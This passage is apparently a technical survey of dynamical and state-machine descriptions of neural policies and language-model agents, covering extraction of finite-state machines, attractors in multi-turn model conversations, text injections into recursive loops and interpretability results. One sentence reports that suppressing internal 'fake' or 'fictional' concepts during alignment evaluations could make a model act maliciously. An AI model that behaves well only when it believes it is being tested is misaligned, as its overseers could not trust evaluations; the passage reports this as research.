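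A machine can also be right when the unit has no time to settle. Suppose the pulses are +3 and −3. Since h lies between −1 and 1, a pulse of +3 always leaves it above 0.76 and a pulse of −3 always leaves it below −0.76. A step without a pulse keeps h on the same side of 0. The high-low machine is therefore exactly right even if a pulse arrives at every step.

In general, a discrete description holds if the state space has regions where all points in a region produce the same action and each possible input moves them all into the same next region. If the gaps between inputs vary, an "input" here includes the gap that follows it. Settling meets this condition by removing the differences between points, while strong inputs move every point to the right region despite them. The condition depends on which inputs can occur, which in a closed loop depends partly on the policy's own actions.

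### Relearning which smell predicts food

*The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits* (Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer, 2007) found a state machine in a circuit of three neurons. The neurons follow the same kind of equation as those in Beer's circle-catching agent. The circuit's weights are fixed, so it has to store anything it learns during its life in the neurons' states.

The circuit receives one of two smells, "up" or "down", and has to open its mouth for edible food and close it for inedible food. In environment A the up smell goes with edible food, and in environment B the down smell does. On each trial the smell lasts 10 units of time, and the circuit is scored on whether its mouth is open or closed during the next 10. After a delay, it receives a positive signal if its response was correct and a negative signal if it was wrong. The environment sometimes switches without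 warning, so the first response after a switch is bound to be wrong. To succeed, the circuit must then reverse its response to both smells, including the one it has not received since the switch.

Eight of ten evolutionary searches for a three-neuron circuit succeeded. The best circuit scored 99.97 per cent on a test that included every possible sequence of ten smells, with a switch at a random point in each.

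Phattanasri and colleagues first used the quasistatic approximation, mapping the circuit's attractors for each of the five possible inputs: no input, either smell, and either signal. With no input, the circuit has two attractors, and the one its state is moving towards between trials stores the environment. If the environment has just changed from A to B and the up smell arrives, the circuit opens its mouth, and the negative signal then moves its state to the side that leads to the other attractor. When the up smell next arrives, the state starts from a different place and the circuit ends with its mouth closed.

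The circuit's state often doesn't reach an attractor before the input changes, so the attractors alone can't serve as the states of a machine. Instead, the researchers recorded the circuit's state at the end of every smell and every positive or negative signal. Over many trials, these recorded states fell into fairly distinct clusters. Labelling each cluster by the environment and the event that had just ended gives eight machine states, and the trajectories between clusters give the transitions. The machine identifies the environment correctly and produces the right mouth movement for each smell.

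In this case, the controller lands in separate regions without settling. The machine has more states than necessary, since the two that follow a negative signal could merge with the two that follow a positive one. The extra states seem to exist because the disturbance from a switch takes one more trial to die out. Some clusters also contain smaller groups, one for each route into the cluster, so an interpreter could equally extract a machine with more states.

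Phattanasri and colleagues stress that the machine summarises the circuit's normal operation and isn't equivalent to its dynamics. The circuit may be able to stay in some of the clusters only for a limited time, and the machine can't be used to predict the effect of a large disturbance. Their best circuit performed well with delays outside the range used in evolution, but some early circuits had evolved on short sequences of trials, and on longer ones they often stopped adjusting to changes of environment after an initial period. A machine extracted from the short sequences would have wrongly predicted that these circuits could go on relearning indefinitely.

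### Turning a game-playing network into a table

Recording the state after each event works when there are three neurons and four kinds of event. But a policy that plays a video game receives a new image at every step, and the analyst has no obvious list of events. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) instead trained a second set of networks to learn the discrete states.

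The method starts with a trained recurrent policy, which is run to collect many hidden states and the features that its early layers extract from each image. Each of these two collections is used to train a separate autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a middle layer and learns to reconstruct it. This middle layer, called the quantising bottleneck, produces a discrete code because each of its units can take only the values −1, 0 and 1.

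They then inserted the two autoencoders into the policy, one after the image features and the other in the connection that carries the hidden state from each step to the next. All information carried between steps now has to pass through a discrete code. Reconstruction is never perfect, which can lower the score, and where it did they fine-tuned the combined network to match the original policy's action probabilities. Matching probabilities made training much more stable than matching only the chosen action.

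The remaining steps involve no neural network training. Koul and colleagues ran the modified policy and built the machine's table by recording the old memory code, image code, new memory code and action for every transition. A standard algorithm then merged states and observations that could be combined without contradicting the table.

On three artificial tasks whose smallest machine was known, this procedure recovered it in 11 of 12 attempts. However, the result could depend heavily on the size of the bottleneck. One network learned to recognise strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which takes four states. A bottleneck of 16 units gave four states, while one of 8 units gave 115 states and errors on 4 per cent of strings.

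The table below gives results for six Atari games. The ranges cover four combinations of bottleneck sizes. The policies had only 32 recurrent units, and the scores are of historical interest.

| Game | Policy's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
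| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

In Breakout, a player who has cleared the first board must press the fire button to continue. The original policy did this, but the extracted machine didn't, so its game timed out. The autoencoders were trained on few examples of that moment and reconstructed it badly. The average reconstruction error can therefore be small even when the machine fails at a rare but decisive step.

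The machines also appeared to show how each policy used its memory. The Freeway machine always moves up. The Bowling machine has only one observation symbol, so it ignores the screen (open-loop control) and runs through a fixed sequence of actions that ends in a repeating cycle. In the Pong machine, the current observation alone determines the next state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy needed no memory.

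### What the small machines explain

Two of the same researchers, with new colleagues, later found these machines hard for people to learn from. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) show that after merging, a single state covers moments of a game that a person would see as quite unrelated. For example, one state of a Ms. Pac-Man machine covers an early screen full of rewards, a screen with a ghost close by, and a nearly empty screen at the end.

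The algorithm that merges states dates from 1959 and was designed for transition tables with empty cells. A Pong machine with 380 states and 374 observations has about 142,000 cells, and each step of play fills at most one. The algorithm can merge two states if none of their filled cells conflict, so a small machine may partly reflect how few situations came up during recording.

Danesh and colleagues start from the unmerged machine and simplify only how it is drawn. For example, they replace a run of states that has a single way forward with one arrow. This leaves the decision points, which are the states from which different observations lead to different next states. One Bowling machine had 630 states but only five decision points.

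They then tested whether the decisions mattered. At each decision point they removed the least-used branch, sent the machine down the most-used one instead, and made the change permanent if the score didn't fall. In all seven Atari games they studied, this removed every decision point. One Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. A second training method produced policies with higher scores, but pruning removed all of their decision points too.

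The Pong policy seemed to depend on one decision per round, which selected among three loops. The images that determined this decision were almost identical. The ball started in a slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the policy had learned a separate routine for each, although one was enough. The pixels that influenced the choice were on the ball and the tips of the paddles, so highlighting them could easily have misled someone into thinking the policy was aiming.

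Koul and colleagues describe a Pong policy that needs only the current image, whereas Danesh and colleagues end with a machine that needs memory but not the image. They trained separate networks using the same procedure, and both accounts can explain the score. The games are deterministic, so a machine that always takes the same action in the same state plays the same game every time. Along that one path, either the current image or a count of the steps is enough to identify the next action. Someone would have to move the ball by hand to find out which of the two a policy relies on.

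Pruning can't settle whether the network ignored the screen, because it changes the policy. It shows only that the branches weren't needed for the score. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic game has some open-loop solution, and they observe that their networks do respond to the image, but not in a way that helps. The result is still a good reason not to infer a strategy from what a policy attends to.

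The method was more informative on control tasks with random starting conditions. For balancing a pole on a cart, pruning left a machine with four states and two decision points that still earned the maximum score of 500. It pushes the cart left until the pole's velocity turns positive, then pushes right, and uses the pole's velocity and angle to decide when to switch back. For landing a spacecraft, one machine still had 184 decision points and 1,387 states after pruning, and the researchers could explain individual decisions but not the machine as a whole.

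The approach failed on stochastic versions of the Atari games. Different episodes mostly visited different discrete states, so the table kept growing. Danesh and colleagues suggest that either their quantisation was inadequate or the policies had in effect stored many separate sequences of moves and followed whichever was closest. If the second explanation is right, a better extraction method wouldn't help, because no small machine exists for these policies.

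### Proofs about the machine and about the network

More recent work uses extraction mainly to obtain guarantees. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a recurrent policy for an environment that it can only partly observe, and then fit a finite-state controller to samples of its behaviour. They don't look at the hidden state at all. Because they have an exact model of the environment, they can combine it with the controller. If the environment is in state s, with observation z, and the controller is in memory state n, the probability of moving to s′ and n′ is

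η(n′ | n, z) Σₐ δ(a | n, z) T(s′ | s, a).

Here δ gives the controller's probability of each action a, η gives the probability of its next memory state, and T describes the environment. The closed loop is the same as before, except that a short list of memory states replaces the continuous hidden state. Software can calculate the controller's expected reward from these probabilities, but it can generally only estimate the original network's reward by running the network many times.

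The calculated figure describes the controller. The controller must match the network if it is used to explain the network, but not if an engineer deploys it in the network's place. Closely reproducing the network's recorded behaviour isn't enough to explain it. Ger and Barak's two networks gave similar responses to recorded inputs, but only one could control the mass.

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, come closer to a guarantee about the network itself. Their networks do arithmetic on an unlimited grid of symbols, reading one cell at a time, writing a symbol and moving to a neighbouring cell. The hidden state follows

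h(t) = A[x(t)] h(t−1),

where A[x] is a matrix of weights for the symbol x. The training data are traces of a hand-written program at work, which show what it read, wrote and did but not its internal states. After training on additions of numbers with at most three digits, the networks passed tests on numbers with 5,000 digits.

To extract a machine, Papazov and colleagues group hidden states that lie within a certain distance of one another and check whether all members of each group lead to the same next group. If not, they halve the distance and try again. They prove that the extracted machines follow the same procedure as the original programs for inputs of any length. One of these machines can simulate any Turing machine, although the network it was extracted from was trained on only 75 traces from five programs.

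The proofs extend to the networks only under assumptions about stability, which Papazov and colleagues support with experiments. The one-unit example shows why these assumptions are needed. The second of its three pulses seemed to leave the unit's state intact but lowered its value slightly, and the third flipped it. Similarly, if an error grew slightly with each digit, a network could pass a test on 5,000 digits and still get a longer sum wrong.

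### Whether the machine is in the network

Some finite-state machine can be extracted from any recurrent network, so extracting one is not evidence of a discrete program. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a procedure that starts by treating the hidden state after each input sequence as a separate state. For all binary sequences of up to ten symbols, this can give up to 2,047 states, and the resulting machine reproduces the network's output on every sequence. Evidence of a discrete program has to come from what happens when the analyst merges these states.

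Most methods merge states that are close together. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this relies on the hypothesis that hidden states with similar meanings cluster. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) takes the high accuracy of its extracted machines as support for this hypothesis in recurrent networks, but notes that attempts to extract machines from transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have had mixed success. Nearby states can still behave differently. The single unit's states of 0.39 and 0.23 are close, but after two quiet steps and another pulse they end up at different attractors. Papazov and colleagues' consistency check would separate them if the recorded inputs included that sequence.

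The clusters of hidden states in an extracted machine need not be attractors. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) studies networks trained to imitate a process that jumps at random between discrete states. With no input, these networks have a single fixed point. Random input keeps the hidden state moving around a closed orbit, where it slows down in a few regions and crosses between them through small "kick zones". The discrete states last only as long as the input does, so an analyst who looked only for attractors would have missed them.

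Good performance also guarantees part of the result. Any circuit that always responds correctly in the smell task must be in different states after histories that require different responses. So it isn't surprising that all the successful fixed-weight circuits gave machines that reduce to the same smallest machine, because the task requires that one. The tight clusters, however, are a finding about the circuit, because the task doesn't require the states after different histories with the same correct response to lie close together. A circuit could have kept a detailed trace of every past trial.

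Interventions would provide stronger evidence. If the machine is right, moving the hidden state to another point in the same region should not meaningfully change later behaviour. Phattanasri and colleagues report that the circuit still works normally after small disturbances to the recorded states. Moving the state into a different region should produce the behaviour the machine predicts there. For example, while a circuit is responding correctly in environment A, an experimenter could set its three neurons to values typical of environment B and check whether it reverses its response to the next smell.

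An analyst still chooses when to sample the state and where to draw the boundaries, and several choices may fit the same data, as with the circuits in Méloux and colleagues' networks. How much the choice matters depends on the network and its inputs. With pulses of +3 and −3, the single unit's state never falls between −0.76 and 0.76, so a boundary anywhere in that gap gives the same machine. With pulses of −1.5 at any spacing, no division into two regions gives an accurate machine. A pulse flips the unit if the unit has just received another pulse, but not if it is resting at the upper attractor. A unit that is already low stays low without any pulse, so an accurate machine needs at least three states.

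## Language models acting in a loop

When a language model works as an agent, its memory is a text that anyone can read. The model is a network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Some of the resulting text is a command, such as a web search or some code to run. The program carries out the command and appends the result. If c is the text so far, a is the model's latest output and o is what comes back from outside, then

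c(t+1) = c(t) ⌢ a(t) ⌢ o(t+1),

where ⌢ means "followed by". The text does the job of a recurrent network's hidden state. The weights stay fixed, and the program could use the text to recompute any activity that the model stores between tokens. The closed loop's state is therefore the pair (s, c), where s is the state of the computer, website or person at the other end.

Text is already discrete, so there is no need to extract a state machine from a language model's policy. But a table of its states would be far too large to be useful, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

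A text that only grows never returns to an earlier state, so the loop has no resting points or cycles in the strict sense. Some summary of the text, such as its topic or tone, can still settle, and researchers have to choose which summary to measure. A loop that discards old text can return to an earlier state. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model repeatedly paraphrased its own last output and settled into a cycle of period two. The one-unit network with a weight of −2 alternates in the same way.

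### Layers, tokens and turns

Researchers use the word "dynamics" for three different sequences in language models. The shortest runs from layer to layer while the model computes a single token. Most language models are transformers, which pass a long list of numbers called the residual stream through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to it:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + f_ℓ(h(ℓ))

This resembles the small steps a computer takes to approximate a differential equation, so some researchers treat depth as time. But the rule f_ℓ has different weights at each layer and also depends on earlier tokens, and the process stops after a fixed number of layers.

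A language model applies the same weights at each token step, to a text that grows as it generates. Each turn is a whole message, and another speaker or a tool responds before the model's next one. Only the sequence of turns includes the environment. A model whose internal activity recovers from a disturbance while processing one token could still drift away from its task over fifty turns.

### Trajectories through the layers

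In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) studied how the residual stream changes from layer to layer in Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer open model from Meta. They recorded it twice per layer, at the last token of each passage. To look for attractors, they "teleported" the state at one layer to a point on a grid and followed it through the remaining layers. The grid lay in the plane of the two directions along which the recorded states varied most.

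When the state was displaced at layer 7, 15 or 23, it tended to move back towards its usual path. When it was displaced at layer 0, it often ended far from that path, and the deviation was worse still at layer 31, where hardly any layers remain for it to recover. These results only loosely fit the abstract's claim that the attractor-like behaviour occurs in the lower layers.

This test does perturb the state, but it used only one prompt. Teleporting is also a drastic change, because it keeps two numbers and sets the rest of a 4,096-number state to its average. A state could return to its usual place in the plane and still lead to a different next word.

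Fernando and Guitchounts also report that individual units trace "unstable periodic orbits". They plotted each unit's value against its rate of change and counted about 10.7 rotations on the way through the network. This count shows that the values fluctuate, roughly once every six steps, but not that they repeat an orbit. Any quantity that rises and falls will circle in such a plot, because the point moves right while the value increases and left while it decreases.

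*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) finds oscillations of about the same strength whatever the subject or model size, and attributes them to the transformer architecture. If that is right, the oscillations can't explain why a model gives one answer rather than another. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) uses movement between layers as a signal of whether an answer is correct, but argues that the movement is not enough to determine the computation.

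### Two copies in conversation

The best-known turn-to-turn result comes from the system card (a published test report) that Anthropic released for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Researchers connected two copies of a model and let them talk without a set task. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the experimenter recalls that basically all of the conversations turned to consciousness and philosophy, then spirals of gratitude, then something like spiritual bliss. Ko and Geiping report that more than 90 per cent of Claude Opus 4's conversations followed this progression.

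Anthropic called the endpoint an attractor state. But the conversations all started with almost no content, so they show where the model goes from one kind of beginning, not whether it returns after a disturbance. The system card also describes automated evaluations that gave models a task or role. About 13 per cent of those interactions reached the same state within 50 turns, according to the passage reprinted in *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, so models can reach it from quite different starting points.

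In the second result, the copies could end the conversation, and they did so after about seven turns. According to Anthropic's description, reprinted in Nautilus, these shorter conversations covered consciousness and gratitude but typically ended before the spiritual stage. So the endpoint depends partly on whether the loop requires the copies to keep talking.

Anthropic later ran a larger comparison, which *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises. It covered seven models, with 200 conversations of 30 turns each and varied wording in the opening instruction. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4 (about 72 per cent) and Opus 4 (about 35 per cent). Opus 4.6 most often discussed performativity (46 per cent), and Haiku 4.5 the conversation itself (50 per cent). The gap between 35 and 90 per cent for Opus 4 may come from the new instructions, or from counting only a conversation's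 main topic instead of every topic that came up.

Ko and Geiping credit the essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* with the proposed explanation that each copy slightly intensifies its partner's tendencies. If every reply strengthened a theme by 10 per cent, 30 replies would strengthen it about 17-fold. This could explain why conversations leave their starting point. An attractor also requires something that stops the growth, as the flattening of tanh does in the one-unit network.

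Ko and Geiping looked for similar endpoints in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into 384 numbers that summarise its meaning, then compared where debates between two copies of the same model ended. Their separation score divides the average squared distance between one model's endpoints and its nearest neighbour's by the spread of the first model's own endpoints. They take a score above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But a little algebra turns the score into

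S = 1 + (W_B + D²)/W_A,

where W_A and W_B are the two models' spreads and D is the distance between the centres of their endpoints. This is always above 1, and two models with identical endpoints would score 2. The reported scores run from 1.50 to 4.08, with four of the eight below 2, so passing the threshold establishes nothing.

Their plots are better evidence, since the models' average paths start together and move apart. Selected debates also ended in comparable regions when repeated with three random seeds. When two different models debated, Claude Haiku tended to draw its partners towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano easily shifted towards its partner's. Researchers could test for attractors by letting a model debate a different model for ten turns, then replacing the partner with a copy of the first model and checking whether the conversation drifts back.

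### Disturbing the loop

In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) disturbed loops and tested whether they returned to their earlier behavior. He fed GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, its own output for 30 steps and injected a passage of text at one step. He then clustered the texts by meaning. In the main set-up, the program appended each output to a transcript but showed the model only the last 12,000 characters.

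Even without an injection, two runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35 per cent of the time, because the program picks tokens at random. An injection of 40 tokens, or about two sentences, raised this to about 50 per cent, and larger injections raised it to at most about 67 per cent. Someone who ignored this 35 per cent baseline would greatly overestimate the effect of a short injection.

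Kaplanski also counted the runs that left their original cluster after the injection and were still outside it at the end. With 400 injected tokens, about 36 per cent of runs did so. When the program kept the whole transcript, the share passed 50 per cent at around 400 tokens and reached 75 to 80 per cent at 1,500. At these high doses, about 96 per cent of runs left their cluster at first, so about one in five of those had returned by the end.

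Both set-ups used the same model, so how well the loop recovered depended on how much text the program kept. With the shorter memory, the program had usually dropped the injected passage before the final measurement, so some of the apparent stability was due to forgetting. The program can also make a loop look fragile. When each output replaced the whole text, nearly every injection changed the outcome, but only because the injected passage had become the new state. When the model saw the passage once and the program didn't store it, 12 to 32 per cent of injections changed the outcome.

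Any attractors in these loops are weaker than those in the maze policies that Li and colleagues disturbed, where two nearly identical runs usually converged. The clusters also depend on how the analyst divides up the texts. Kaplanski's experiments are still the most direct test in this group of studies of whether a loop returns to an attractor, but they cover two small models from one company and involve no tools.

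### A rhyme chosen in advance

The main evidence for modular description comes from tracing how a model computes one token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Because the model's individual neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, the researchers used a replacement model, a method described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. The replacement model approximates part of the network with 30 million "features", which often correspond to a recognisable concept. Most features are inactive at any moment.

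An attribution graph shows which features influenced one another and the output on a particular prompt. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by strengthening or suppressing the same features in that model.

In one case the model had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so that they suited "habit" instead. In another test, steering the model away from "rabbit" and "habit" and towards "green" worked only at the line break.

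The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. Editing the Sokoban network's plans gave similar evidence. In both cases, an early internal state represents a later output, and changing that state changes the steps leading up to that output. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, call this implicit planning and propose simpler ways to test for it.

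Some language models may rhyme without relying on a plan formed at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In all three, a simple probe could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, and more clearly in larger models. But when they transplanted activity between prompts, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. The probe results alone would have suggested that all three families planned their rhymes at the line break.

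Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graph captures a small fraction of the mechanism.

The replacement model can distort the mechanism too. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the kind of replacement that Lindsey and colleagues used on a toy network whose true computation is known. The replacement could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps that gave the same answers. This error would hide intermediate steps, so it casts less doubt on cases where the graph shows one and an intervention confirms it. For instance, the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas" includes Texas, and replacing the Texas features with California ones made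 the model answer Sacramento.

### A shared workspace

Anthropic researchers later looked for a format that many parts of a model might share. They published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026, along with a plain summary, *A global workspace in language models*. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which specialised processes in the brain make their results available to other processes through a common workspace.

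The method starts with a disturbance. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t),

which is the effect of a small change at token t on the final layer at the same or a later token t′. They averaged over tokens and 1,000 prompts, then used the model's output weights to find a direction for each word in the vocabulary. Activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the word "spider" at some point. A state belongs to what they call the J-space if it combines only a few of these directions, typically up to 25.

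Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and a "spider" component is active in its middle layers even though the word isn't in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the "spider" and "ant" components, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swapping components this way produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

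The researchers also tested whether the J-space affected the model's answers more than the rest of the representation did. They found each unspoken concept by a separate method and split its representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part, which held only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the much larger outside part changed it in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they held the relevant J-space activity fixed.

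Some tasks bypass the J-space. When a model was given a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed the author it named from García Márquez to Hugo, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Another test removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, with a few exceptions for words the model was about to produce. The most severe version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely fell.

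The J-space therefore meets much of the definition of a functional module, although it is a set of directions rather than a separate group of units. It is also closer to a shared channel than to a specialist part. The paper doesn't claim to have found encapsulated modules of Fodor's kind around it. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activity, but this figure doesn't measure its share of behaviour. Some small components matter a great deal for one task and hardly at all for another.

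One of the paper's experiments also supports a dynamical description. The researchers replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' input vectors and gradually changed the proportions. In the early layers, the state followed the proportions fairly smoothly. Starting a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed near one country's usual state or the other's and switched sharply between them. The competing channels in the Sokoban network amplify small differences in a similar way. The mixing experiment is better evidence of attractor-like behaviour between layers than the teleporting experiment, because it covers sixteen pairs of countries in forty sentences and many of its inputs lie close to the boundary between two outcomes.

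### From one token to a long task

Removing J-space activity hurt the model's performance in mathematics much less when the model wrote out its working. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't have to hold intermediate results internally when it writes them down. In a loop, those results become part of the state c and remain available at later steps. Anyone interpreting the model's behavior on a long task therefore needs to know which earlier passages it draws on, as well as what it computes at a single token.

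Attribution graphs don't explain how a model selects which earlier text to use. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, makes that selection, and Lindsey and colleagues take the attention pattern as given. This may leave out little when the model writes a couplet, but an agent with fifty search results in its context has to select the relevant one, and the graph would show only what happens after that selection.

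The text can also describe the computation incorrectly. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. But the graph showed one pathway estimating the sum and another finding its last digit. The description was harmless there, but in a longer task such a description would stay in the text, and the model might rely on it later.

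Small errors in an explanation also accumulate over many steps. If an account of a model predicts its next action correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it has about a 13 per cent chance of predicting 200 actions in a row. How much this affects a forecast of where the task ends depends on the loop. One wrong prediction may hardly affect the forecast if the agent notices and reverses its mistakes, but may make it useless if each mistake leads to another. Tracing individual tokens can't distinguish these cases.

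Most of the evidence concerns text prediction rather than action. The studies of rhymes, two-step questions and layer trajectories involve no environment that responds. Conversations and recursive loops have feedback, but it consists only of more text from a model. In one workspace experiment, the model decided between A and B after reading a history of earlier choices, but its decision had no consequences. Swapping the "repeat" and "switch" directions reversed the decision.

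The results closest to an agent's behaviour come from safety evaluations. One is that 13 per cent of interactions with a task or role entered the bliss state. The workspace paper also reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" were sometimes active internally during alignment evaluations, and that removing them could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. This links an internal state to how a model acts in a simulated situation, though it doesn't show how the effect develops over a long task.

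Researchers could stop an agent partway through a task, change one internal concept or one tool result, and run it many times from that point. They would need just as many unaltered continuations for comparison, since Kaplanski's undisturbed runs often diverged on their own.

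## What each description implies for interpreting and checking a policy

Someone approving a trained policy for use will want to know what it will do in untested situations and what will happen if an engineer changes part of it. They may also want to know whether it contains a model of its world, and where its goal is. Dynamical and modular descriptions both help answer these questions, but they fail in different cases.

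### What will the policy do elsewhere?

Nasir and Zenati look for traps, where a policy gets stuck away from its goal, by following the closed loop from many starting states. If f is the loop's one-step update, applying it N times gives the flow map Φ, which takes each starting state to the state N steps later.

They then measure how far the flow map pulls neighbouring starts apart. If J is the matrix of derivatives of Φ at s, the most that Φ can stretch a tiny displacement is √λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

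σ(s) = (1/N) ln √λ.

For example, if the worst displacement grows eightfold in 20 steps, σ is about 0.10. On a map of σ, high values form ridges between neighbouring starting points whose trajectories end up far apart. A ridge might separate two neighbouring squares, for instance, if the agent goes around one end of a wall from the first square and the other end from the second.

Nasir and Zenati interpret ridges beside obstacles as protective barriers, and they average σ over the squares next to obstacles to get a safety score. They find attractors by running the policy from many random starts and counting where the runs end. Peaks outside the goal may be traps. For one trap score, they divide the summed heights of the larger peaks by the height of the peak at the goal. For a second, they restart the policy from each peak and discount the peak if the policy reaches the goal.

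Nasir and Zenati trained agents on three small grid worlds. In one with a U-shaped obstacle, the first trap score was still 1.23 after 1,200 training episodes, which alone would suggest that the traps outweighed the goal. The second score was 0.07, so most of the peaks were places the agent often passed through on its way to the goal, not traps. In a world with scattered blocks, the second score was 0.055, which they attribute to a minor but persistent trap.

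The barrier score is less convincing. With a single wall, it rose from 0.004 before training to 0.099 after, but with scattered blocks it was 0.085 before and 0.081 after, so it didn't distinguish the trained policy from the untrained one. The exponent measures how strongly neighbouring runs separate, not where they go, so a line between starts that get past a wall and starts that get stuck against it would also be a ridge. The published algorithm compares each square with its neighbours but calculates destinations only for free squares, so the values next to an obstacle may depend on how the program fills in the blocked squares.

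Nasir and Zenati also analysed policies that other people had trained. Both trap scores were zero for each of two tasks, driving a car out of a valley and balancing a pendulum. These tasks have only two state variables, so a two-dimensional map can cover both variables. Landing a spacecraft has eight, and 100 values of each would give 10¹⁶ starting states. Nasir and Zenati therefore varied only the lander's position and set its velocities, angle and leg contacts to zero. Both trap scores were 3.90, because two regions away from the landing pad collected more runs than the pad did.

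The paper calls this lander policy demonstrably unsafe. The map shows failures when the lander starts motionless and level at arbitrary points in the sky, but a lander is rarely in such a state, so the 3.90 figure is weak evidence about ordinary landings. Finding no traps in this slice would not have ruled out traps outside it. A recurrent policy would be even harder to check, because each hidden unit adds a dimension.

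The same exponent gives a formal guarantee. If σ is at most σ_max throughout a convex region, two runs that start in that region a distance δ apart are at most δ exp(σ_max N) apart after N steps. For the pendulum, σ_max was about 0.716 over 20 steps, so the gap could grow by a factor of about 1.65 million. Guaranteeing a final gap below 0.05 therefore requires a starting gap below 0.00000003. No real sensor is that precise. The policy evidently tolerates far larger disturbances, since every run that Nasir and Zenati simulated ended upright.

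If nearby runs keep separating, even an exact copy of the policy and its environment can predict a run only a short way ahead. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines the Lyapunov time as 1/λ, where λ is here the long-run rate of separation, and treats this time as the limit on how far ahead the state can be usefully predicted. At a rate of 0.1 per step, an error of 0.001 grows to 1 after about 69 steps, and measuring the initial state ten times more precisely adds only about 23 steps. An interpreter may still be able to predict how often the policy ends up in each region of the state space. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates these separation rates, called Lyapunov exponents, for fully trained policies and examines how small disturbances to the state reduce the policies' total reward.

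Checking stability at one point isn't enough. *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (2026) reports that a recurrent network trained to predict a physical system looked stable in a one-step test but not when it ran on its own output. According to the paper, this happens because the run drifts away from the tested states and disturbances can grow large enough to leave the stable region.

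A changed environment can also create or remove attractors while the weights stay the same. Suppose a policy steers a cart towards the centre of a lane. The cart's distance from the centre is s, the action is a = −tanh(1.5s), and the floor determines how far each action moves the cart:

s(t+1) = s(t) + b a(t).

On the training floor, b = 1. Near the centre, each step multiplies s by 1 − 1.5b, which is −0.5, so the cart overshoots a little and settles. On a floor where b = 1.5, the factor is −1.25, so the centre is no longer an attractor and the cart ends up jumping between two points, 0.41 either side of it. The bifurcation is at b = 4/3. If the training floor slopes enough to shift the cart by 0.3 per step, the cart settles 0.21 off centre.

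An interpreter who knows the policy and the floor separately can work out all of this, but f for the training floor alone isn't enough, because it doesn't separate their contributions. So even a purely dynamical forecast about a new environment needs one modular boundary, between the policy and the world.

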